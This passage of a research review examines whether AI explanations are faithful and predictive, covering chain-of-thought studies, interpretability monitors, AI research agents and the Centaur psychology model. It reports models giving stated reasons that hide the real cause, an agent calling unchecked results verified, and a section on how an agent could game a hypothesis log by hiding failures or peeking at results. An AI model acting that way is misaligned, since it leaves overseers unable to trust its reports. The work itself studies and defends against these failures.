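After training, Qwen3-8B cited the hint as a reason for its answer about equally often whether or not the hint had changed that answer, so its explanations still gave almost no indication of which answers the hint had changed. Looking only at cases where the hint mattered would have made training seem to improve the model's faithfulness a lot. Opus cited users' opinions every time, even when they had no effect. Tests that count how often a model mentions using a hint should therefore always include cases where the hint had no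 effect. The larger Qwen model did improve, because training widened the gap between how often it cited hints that had changed its answer and hints that hadn't. This gap grew for opinions and, slightly, for exam hints.

Unfaithful reasoning also turned up without planted hints. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 trials. The chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and moving it to the end reduced this to 4 of 30. The stated reason is substantive because it implies that the order should not matter, but the experiment contradicts that implication.

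A chain of thought can also omit the cause of a response. Another user requested an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In most of these, it planned the geopolitics in its chain of thought but did not discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking descriptions to 3 in 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson evidently overrode the request.

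Karvonen and colleagues' results on self-explanations look less encouraging than Mayne and colleagues', probably largely because the studies chose different cases. A model that classifies patients can mention the few features that matter. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and its cause could be a single phrase in a long conversation. Good scores on routine classification are therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its own mistakes.

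### Descriptions of neurons and internal activity

Researchers also use AI to describe what happens inside a model. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of one neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and write a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how closely the predicted activations correlated with the real ones. A description such as "words that activate this neuron" would fail this forecasting test because it doesn't identify which words those are.

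Jing Huang and colleagues showed later that year, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, that a good score can be misleading. A neuron described as responding to years should respond to all years and to nothing else, and changing its activation should change how the model handles years. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described. A description can therefore predict activations and still fail to explain the model's behaviour.

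Newer methods describe activity across many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into a small number of recurring patterns, called features, each with its own description. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first copy, V, turns an activation a into text, and the second, R, turns the text back into an activation,

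â = R(V(a)).

Training rewards the pair for making â close to a. The text must therefore carry information about the activation, but the objective doesn't directly require it to be readable or true. The second copy could learn to rely on a phrase that means something else to a human reader. A description of the general topic might also be enough to recover much of the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. AI agents given these descriptions also did better than other agents at investigating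 a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help predict the effects of editing a prompt. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the scores for claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Information given to the observer | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
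|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. Allowing more queries did not help. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's text explicitly gave the cause in only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

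A description can be relevant and still mislead. In one case, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text described Gemma as listing famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. An observer that saw only the conversation had identified where the name came from.

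Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools are better at finding behaviour that researchers have implanted through training. An implanted secret often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which of the many things there mattered.

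They also checked whether an AI could have guessed the causes in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' four case studies without the tool. They gave two earlier Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The description alone was therefore often enough to suggest the cause, though the tool may still have supplied evidence for it.

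In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from seeking a full account of models' mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A full account had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text seemed tractable, and the company was already building monitors that used this approach. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

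One reason Lindsey gives for the shift is that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor can be useful without explaining what it detects. To raise an alarm, it may only need to detect that a model's activity represents a plan to hide something, whereas explaining the plan would require identifying what in the prompt or the training produced it.

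### From the model to the outside world

Much of this experimental design also works for testing explanations of rust or bacteria. The tester can have another model explain the same result, which is a better control than a donor explanation from an unrelated case. The tester can take false claims from serious hypotheses that failed, so that forecasters can't reject them by common sense. The tester can also discard results too close to the cut-off to call, and repeat experiments to measure how predictable the outcome is. Without repeats, a low normalized gain could mean either a poor explanation or a noisy experiment.

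Experiments on a model are unusually easy to interpret. The model receives only the text of the prompt, so replacing one patient's description with another's changes all the information the model has about the case. Two real patients whose records differ only in age may also differ in diet, genes and much else. Comparing the model's diagnoses for these patients can therefore show that age affects the diagnosis without showing that age affects the disease. Experiments on models are also cheap. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost one or two dollars in fees for the AI investigator, whereas a single experiment on bacteria can take days.

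An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers even when those answers are wrong. Across the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations of high-confidence answers raised the observers' accuracy in predicting the models by about 12 percentage points, but only 57% of those answers were correct. A doctor who read such an explanation might learn how the model would classify the next patient but very little about who has heart disease. Even if models have some privileged access to their own reasoning, that access would not give them special information about hearts or rusting iron.

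Faithfulness affects how much weight an answer deserves as evidence. Suppose a user's neighbour thinks salt made some nails rust, and a model gives the same explanation. The model's answer gives the neighbour's theory some independent support if the model would have produced it anyway, but not if it produces that answer only when the prompt mentions the neighbour, because then it is repeating the neighbour's opinion.

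## Making AI research agents predict before they see results

AI research agents can run experiments themselves, so they could apply the forecasting test to their own explanations. Before each experiment, the agent would write down what its current explanation implies about the result, and then revise the explanation if the result contradicted it. Agents often skip these steps unless the surrounding software enforces them.

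### What agents do unprompted

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. In one domain, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for precipitates, with a limited amount of sample. In another, it had to work out the layout of a hidden resistor network from measurements between pairs of points. Other domains, such as molecular simulation, mostly required the agent to follow a known procedure.

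The researchers then studied traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps, for example as stating a hypothesis, running a test or updating a belief, and linked steps that depended on each other. It had to quote the trace for every label and link, and a program checked the quotes. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels agreed with a human annotator's 95.7% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The researchers could use the labels and links to search for patterns such as a hypothesis with no test linked to it. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the percentages come from 619 annotated tasks.

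| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Not all of these figures describe faults. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of traces) in the procedural domains, where they also performed best. An agent following a standard procedure may have no reason to act on every reading. The 26% is also a share of all traces, including any where the first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to refute. It is more worrying that in domains that called for forming and testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces and left claims untested in 63%. On the hardest ion-identification tasks, even the best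 combination of model and software scored below 60%.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model won't fix this. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of software accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two kinds of software, and neither forced the agent to commit to a prediction, so their result doesn't show whether requiring one would help.

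The models are also old now. They were a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. More recent evidence is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) examined runs in which agents had made an error. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before its effects showed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. Because every run contained an error, the study doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in runs without one.

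*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that recent models can update beliefs well. In one test, a model had to classify an invented protein from a series of measurements, and the researchers could use Bayes's rule to calculate the correct probability of each class after each result. Models that answered without first reasoning generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the simpler cases exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. With tools for running code, they came close even when no exact formula existed.

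These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Filbry and colleagues' protein test gave the model a fixed list of classes and asked for updated probabilities. An agent doing open-ended research has to notice for itself that a result bears on a hypothesis. The low evidence-grounded accuracy that Zhang and Li measured in agents built on 2026 models also suggests that an agent can analyse data and still not act on them.

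### Plausible mechanisms and poor forecasts

An agent may make wrong predictions even when it can pick out a plausible mechanism. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 published advances into a test called CUSP. For some questions, models had to choose which of four technical approaches would make an advance possible. For others, they had to predict, yes or no, whether the advance would happen by a certain date. On advances published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time but answered only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

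One yes-or-no question was whether, by December 2025, anyone would show that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered no, because such a specific finding seemed unlikely to appear in time. It also wrongly answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

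The two scores are not directly comparable. The multiple-choice question presupposes that someone solved the problem, so a model can eliminate approaches that would not work. The yes-or-no question also depends on whether a team published a particular finding by a particular month, so someone who understood the drug perfectly could still get it wrong.

The yes-or-no score is also weak evidence about forecasting in particular, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its training data ended, which it might have read about. The questions do seem answerable, since people correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions about 100 AI advances, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly with the same background documents. But GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.4, and some participants may have partly remembered the advances.

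CUSP also asked models to propose a method, which makes for a fairer comparison. An AI judge scored the proposals out of 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for resemblance to the method that had worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. The models' average scores for feasibility ranged from 4.8 to 6.0. A different method might also have worked, so a low resemblance score doesn't prove that a proposal was bad.

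*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, rather than what scientists would publish and when. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could make a prediction. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments whose outcome they considered impossible to predict without running them to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

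Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. When models wrote their own background before predicting, most became less accurate. Writing a paragraph of theory before each forecast may therefore make an agent's forecasts less accurate.

Newer models have since replaced those in SciPredict, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents with web access, computing tools and up to eight hours per task. In one task, an agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random rankings, the best agent averaged 0.478 on the public tasks and the worst 0.227. The researchers chose these tasks partly for their difficulty,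 so the scores may understate what agents can do on typical experiments. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which they did not select for difficulty, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than chance.

The agents' rankings correlated with one another at 0.52 but with the measurements at only 0.33, so agents that agree may be making the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra's score did not rise when it worked nearly five times as long. Unsuccessful runs often simulated a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the result. Others began with an accurate ranking and changed it because of an unchecked assumption.

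### Tying each change of belief to evidence

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) designed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that makes an agent keep a permanent record of its hypotheses.

1. The agent registers a hypothesis with an observation that it predicts and the probability that it is true.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result, noting whether this supports the hypothesis, counts against it or is inconclusive.
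3. For a calculation or analysis, it must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the tools store the result but block any change to the probability.
4. It states a new probability and gives its reasons.
5. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It shelves hypotheses that it cannot test further as "dormant" and records why.

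The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge it with others only after attaching evidence or reaching a verdict. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 three problems about crystals. For each family of compounds, it had to find out which structure a particular simulation program favoured and explain the pattern. In one case, the agent suggested that an electronic effect called Jahn–Teller distortion determined how the atoms were arranged. It gave this a probability of 0.50 before testing and 0.14 after. It then proposed a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. In each problem, the agent settled on a rule and checked it by predicting the structures of compounds it had not examined.

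An agent with the same model and simulation tools but an ordinary planning system spent 83% of its steps on tests and recorded no changes in belief. The agent using the protocol changed its beliefs in the step right after new evidence 78% of the time. Each agent was run only three times, and some difference was inevitable because only one had a tool for recording probabilities. The comparison measured how the agents worked, not whether the protocol led to better explanations.

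A further weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence and chooses its own probabilities. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have chosen those hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely enough.

The record lets an outsider check whether a change in probability was reasonable. When the agent lowered the probability of the Jahn–Teller hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.14, the odds fell from 1 to about 0.16. By Bayes's rule, the agent treated its evidence as about six times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, and a reviewer can ask whether the tests were that decisive. This would be easier to judge if the agent had to write down, before each test, how likely each result would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest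 that current models could then calculate the new probability.

### Hypotheses written as causal models

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires an AI research agent to make a prediction before every experiment. Each hypothesis is a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, with an equation for each effect. The agent keeps several competing models and repeats these steps.

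1. Choose the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most.
2. Record what each model predicts.
3. Run the experiment and describe in words how each model went wrong.
4. Revise each model, preferably by changing a number or an equation, and otherwise by adding or removing a cause.
5. Discard any revised model that no longer fits the earlier results.

In one simulated world, the agent had to discover an unfamiliar law of force. After nine rounds, it hypothesized that acceleration is inversely proportional to distance. This predicted too strong a force at medium distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that weakens the force as distance grows. Errors remained at short range, and by round 59 it had replaced the distance r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant that keeps the force from growing without limit as the objects meet.

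The table gives results for simulated physics with GPT-5.5. The last three rows each change one part of EvoSCM.

| System | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% | 0.0283 |
| EvoSCM | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| With only one hypothesis at a time | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| With randomly chosen experiments | 47.5% | 0.1050 |
| With hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.2% | 0.0782 |

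EvoSCM's error was about a hundredth of the ordinary agent's, and it needed fewer experiments. When its hypotheses were written in prose, it did no better than the ordinary agent. One likely reason is that an agent has some freedom to decide what a paragraph predicted after seeing the results, whereas an equation gives a definite number. The forecasting studies showed that predictions can still be made in prose, but an agent that tests its own prose has to be stricter about what follows from it.

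A causal model can also contain a label in place of an explanation. EvoSCM lets the agent add hidden causes, so a model of opium could include a hidden "dormitive virtue" whose only arrow leads to sleep. The diagram would at least make the problem easy to see, because it would show no way for an experimenter to change the hidden cause and no other effect to check.

Zhao and colleagues also gave finished causal models to a weaker model, Qwen3.6. On its own, Qwen3.6 scored 30.7% for explanation. It scored 48.9% with a causal model it had developed using EvoSCM, and 74.0% with one developed by GPT-5.6 Sol. The causal models therefore contained information that another system could use.

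All these tests took place in simulations. Equations generated the data in the physics worlds, so a hypothesis written as equations could be exactly right. In a real laboratory, measurements are noisy, experiments are expensive, and nobody may have thought to measure the variable that matters.

### Explaining to a novice

In BoxingGym, Gandhi and colleagues tested explanations in ordinary language by having a novice model make predictions from another agent's account of its experiments. They scored predictions as

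(e − e₀) / σ₀,

where e is the predictor's error, e₀ is the error from always guessing the average outcome, and σ₀ reflects how much outcomes vary. A negative score means that the predictions beat this simple guess. The agent that ran the experiments also makes predictions, and its score gives the novice a target. If the agent predicts well and the novice does not, the explanation has left out something the agent learned, or the novice couldn't use it.

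Larger models generally wrote explanations that helped the novice more. Gandhi and colleagues also had an agent fit a statistical formula to its data, but this did not consistently improve its predictions because the agent tended to choose formulas that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. EvoSCM's better results suggest that a formula is most useful when the agent must revise it after failed predictions.

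Telling agents what they were studying often made their predictions worse. For example, an agent might assume a signal fades equally in all directions and keep this assumption after further experiments. Zhang and Li's agents likewise followed the data better when they could not recognise the genes.

The models tested in BoxingGym, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the novice was always GPT-4o. *Model Discovery Agent* leaves out two of BoxingGym's ten subjects, emotions and moral judgements, because a language model simulated the human participants. An agent studying those subjects may be learning about that model rather than people, so the explanations' poor results on moral judgements are less informative.

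Another test, *WhatWorkedBench* (2026), examines the agent directly, without a novice. After running a limited number of experiments on a computer program, the agent must predict the effect of every combination of the available changes. This measures what the agent has learned, but an agent could predict well and still write an empty explanation.

### A protocol for a laboratory

A laboratory could combine these ideas without building a new system. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable archive before any simulation or automated test begins. They note that the software running the experiments could register hypotheses automatically, so skipping this step would take a deliberate act. A laboratory could keep a private log in the same way.

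Suppose an agent is investigating why a few bacteria in a flask survive an antibiotic, and its explanation is that these cells were carried over from the overnight culture. The log entry for its next experiment might look like this (the probabilities are made up for illustration):

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Some cells from the overnight culture had not resumed growing when the drug arrived |
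| Main rival | A few cells stop growing at random in any culture |
| Experiment | Let the diluted culture grow for six hours before treatment instead of two |
| Predicted result | Survival falls at least tenfold |
| Probability if the explanation is right | 90% |
| Probability if the rival is right | 20% |
| Check that the experiment worked | The drug kills a standard strain as usual |

The procedure would then be as follows.

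1. The agent fills in the entry, adds the steps that lead from the explanation to the prediction, and lists the data it has already seen.
2. The laboratory's software freezes the entry and only then allows the experiment to start. Later corrections go in a new entry.
3. Separate forecasters predict the result, some from the description alone, some with the explanation added, and some with a donor explanation. At least one should be a person, because Tu and colleagues found that AI agents tend to make similar predictions.
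4. An expert who has not seen the forecasts rates how predictable the result is. SciPredict suggests that experts are good at this, and a failed forecast means less if nobody could have predicted the result.
5. A person or program without access to the forecasts records the result and whether the check succeeded.
6. The software scores every forecast and updates the probability of the explanation from the numbers in the entry.

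If the explanation and its rival are equally likely at first and are the only possibilities, a tenfold fall in survival raises the explanation's probability to about 82%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82. Any other result lowers it to about 11%.

When a prediction fails, the laboratory should first look at the check it chose in advance. If the drug also failed to kill the standard strain, the experiment isn't evidence for or against either explanation, and someone should repeat it. If the check succeeded, the failure counts, and the agent can't dismiss it by finding a new fault in the method. The agent may revise its explanation, but the revision needs a new entry and has to fit all the earlier results. Fitting the result that prompted the revision doesn't count as support for it, so it must also predict the result of another experiment. If each failure leads to another exception and none of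 the revisions predicts anything new, the laboratory should drop the explanation.

### How an agent could game it

An agent could score well by predicting only what everyone expects. Comparing its predictions with the forecasts made from the description alone guards against this, because a safe prediction does no better than those forecasts. Tu and colleagues also kept comparisons out of their tasks if the outcome simply rises or falls with one quantity, such as a concentration, because a model can do well on these by extending the trend.

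A prediction may also have nothing to do with the explanation. The agent might recall a similar experiment or run a simulation, and attach its forecast to whatever explanation it has written. The separate forecasters can detect this, which the agent's own accuracy can't show, because they should predict better with the matching explanation than with a donor, as in the design by Ning and colleagues. The log should also keep the agent's numerical forecast out of the text they read so that they can't copy it.

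An agent that can run tests easily can try many versions and report only the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns of this in studies that use AI agents as participants, where researchers can vary the prompt, the model and the settings with very little effort. A permanent log helps only if readers see all of it, including the abandoned entries. Otherwise, an agent could label its failing hypotheses dormant and appear never to have been wrong.

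A fixed threshold such as 0.8 can be misleading for a similar reason. A hypothesis that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.8 when the evidence favours it by a factor of four. Even if every update follows Bayes's rule with the right probabilities, an agent that keeps testing a false hypothesis until it crosses the threshold has up to a one in four chance of succeeding. For a hypothesis that starts at 0.35, the limit is about 13%, so if an agent proposed 16 false hypotheses at 0.35, about two could end up marked as supported. One remedy is to require another experiment, designed after the hypothesis crosses the threshold, and to report its result whatever it is.

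The agent might also find the result before making its prediction, perhaps in a shared folder or a published paper. Tu and colleagues kept the measurements outside the agent's computing environment, removed identifying names, and told agents to stop if they came across the source study. A laboratory can store its results where the agent can't access them until the software has locked the prediction. An agent could also run a simulation privately before predicting its result, so the software should log every run from the start.

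## When prediction and explanation come apart

In the forecasting tests, better predictions count as evidence that a text explains something. But a tester who overlooks the exceptions will sometimes pass a text that improves forecasts without explaining anything, or reject a good explanation that helps very little with forecasts.

### Flagpoles and barometers

On level ground, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

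s = h / tan θ,

where θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 45°, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. The formula also works in reverse, so anyone with a tape measure can calculate the height from the shadow. The pole's height helps explain the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, which depends on whoever put the pole up. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger devised an early version of this example. It became a standard objection to Hempel's account, because both calculations deduce a fact from a law and some particular circumstances.

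Interventions show the difference between predicting and explaining. Sawing a pole in half halves its shadow, but washing out half the shadow with a floodlight doesn't change the pole's height.

A false explanation can do well on the forecasting test, as a barometer shows. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. Suppose the needle falls on one day in five, and a storm follows on 70% of those days and on 10% of the others. Someone explains storms by saying that the falling needle causes them. A forecaster who can see the needle but doesn't know how it relates to storms can only forecast the overall rate, a 22% chance of a storm, every day. With the false explanation, the same forecaster would do much better, so the explanation would beat both the description baseline and a donor explanation.

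Carrying the barometer up a hill also makes the needle fall, but the chance of a storm stays at 22%. In symbols,

P(storm | needle falls) = 0.70, but P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.22,

where "do" means that someone moved the needle by an intervention. To catch explanations like this one, the tester needs held-out outcomes from experiments that change the supposed cause itself. Where nobody can change it, a successful forecast shows that the pattern holds and leaves its cause open.

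### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

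The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used something like gravity to track planets should need only a few examples. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions of the force's strength. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law every time, so the search and the data did not cause the failure.

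Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when it has few examples. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple quantity calculated from the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for physically very different situations and different predictions for similar ones, which suggests that the network had not organised its knowledge around those properties.

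They found a related pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When one of these networks had to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its training required.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points in each of five systems. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and all three are now old.

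*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network never fully learned which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With these changes, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

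| Past positions visible | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw a longer stretch of the orbit seemed to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, while the one that saw a shorter stretch seemed to calculate a force. The first network's predictions were more accurate, because noise matters less when fitting 100 points. A tester who compared the two on ordinary orbits would therefore prefer the network whose method was less like Newtonian mechanics.

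The remedy is to ask about a disturbed orbit. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and the sun suddenly loses half its mass. The planet's speed satisfies v² = GM/r, where M is the sun's original mass. The escape speed now satisfies v² = 2G(M/2)/r, which also equals GM/r, so Newton's laws imply that the planet leaves for good, while a curve fitted to its past orbit implies another lap. Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based network would generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Their network could not have passed this test, because the central mass was the same in all its training orbits.

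### The dispute over Centaur

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote each experiment as text, with the instructions followed by a record of what one participant saw and did.

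Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average log loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of 64%, and the specialised models gave them 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and a tool for developing one.

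One objection is that Centaur may predict people's choices without using information about the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the sequence of choices, it still did better than them on two. Their work followed Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), in which Centaur still did much better than the specialised models after crucial information was removed.

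These results resemble those of the AI research agents that gave the same answer after their evidence was removed. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions, so it didn't ignore them entirely. A participant's earlier choices are also a legitimate clue to the next one. Liu and Ding's experiment shows that much of Centaur's success doesn't depend on understanding the task, but they don't conclude that the general approach is hopeless.

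*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains how a predictor can do well by relying on a player's earlier choices. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap. Suppose a player picks the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if that rule plays the game itself, it keeps repeating its first choice, even after the odds swap.

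Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices added to the record. It adapted to the swap less well than plain Llama did, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all, although it had been better than Llama at predicting a simulated learner's choices one at a time. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not.

Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same game and found that it scored about as many points as people did, 54.1 against 52.8. Both findings can be right, because two players can earn similar totals in different ways. Predicting the next choice is too easy a test when the model can see all the previous ones. A fairer test has the model generate whole sequences of choices and checks them for the effect the experiment was designed to reveal.

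Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn of an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that a machine works as people do because it gives the same answers. An aeroplane flies, as a bird does, but without flapping its wings. In a game where players choose a spaceship and then an alien to ask for treasure, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, given only information about the game's structure, predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Centaur's good fit is therefore weak evidence that it works as a person does, though the result doesn't show that it works differently.

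*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thought and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The paper argues that even if Centaur behaved like a person, it is unclear what psychologists would have learned.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it and explaining it are separate achievements, and that most of the published evidence supports only the first two. To claim explanation, Wang says, researchers should state what the explanation is supposed to identify, rule out systems that merely write good reasons, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the claim to the tasks and people tested.

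Suppose a language model predicts which gambles people will take and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A second model that saw only the predicted choices could write the same reason afterwards. To test whether loss aversion explains the choices, an experimenter could describe the same final amounts to some people as gains from nothing and to others as losses from $100. Loss aversion implies that the two groups will choose differently, while caring only about the final amounts implies that they won't. Wang's paper is an argument without new experiments, but its reason-writer would be a useful control in the forecasting test, alongside a donor explanation.

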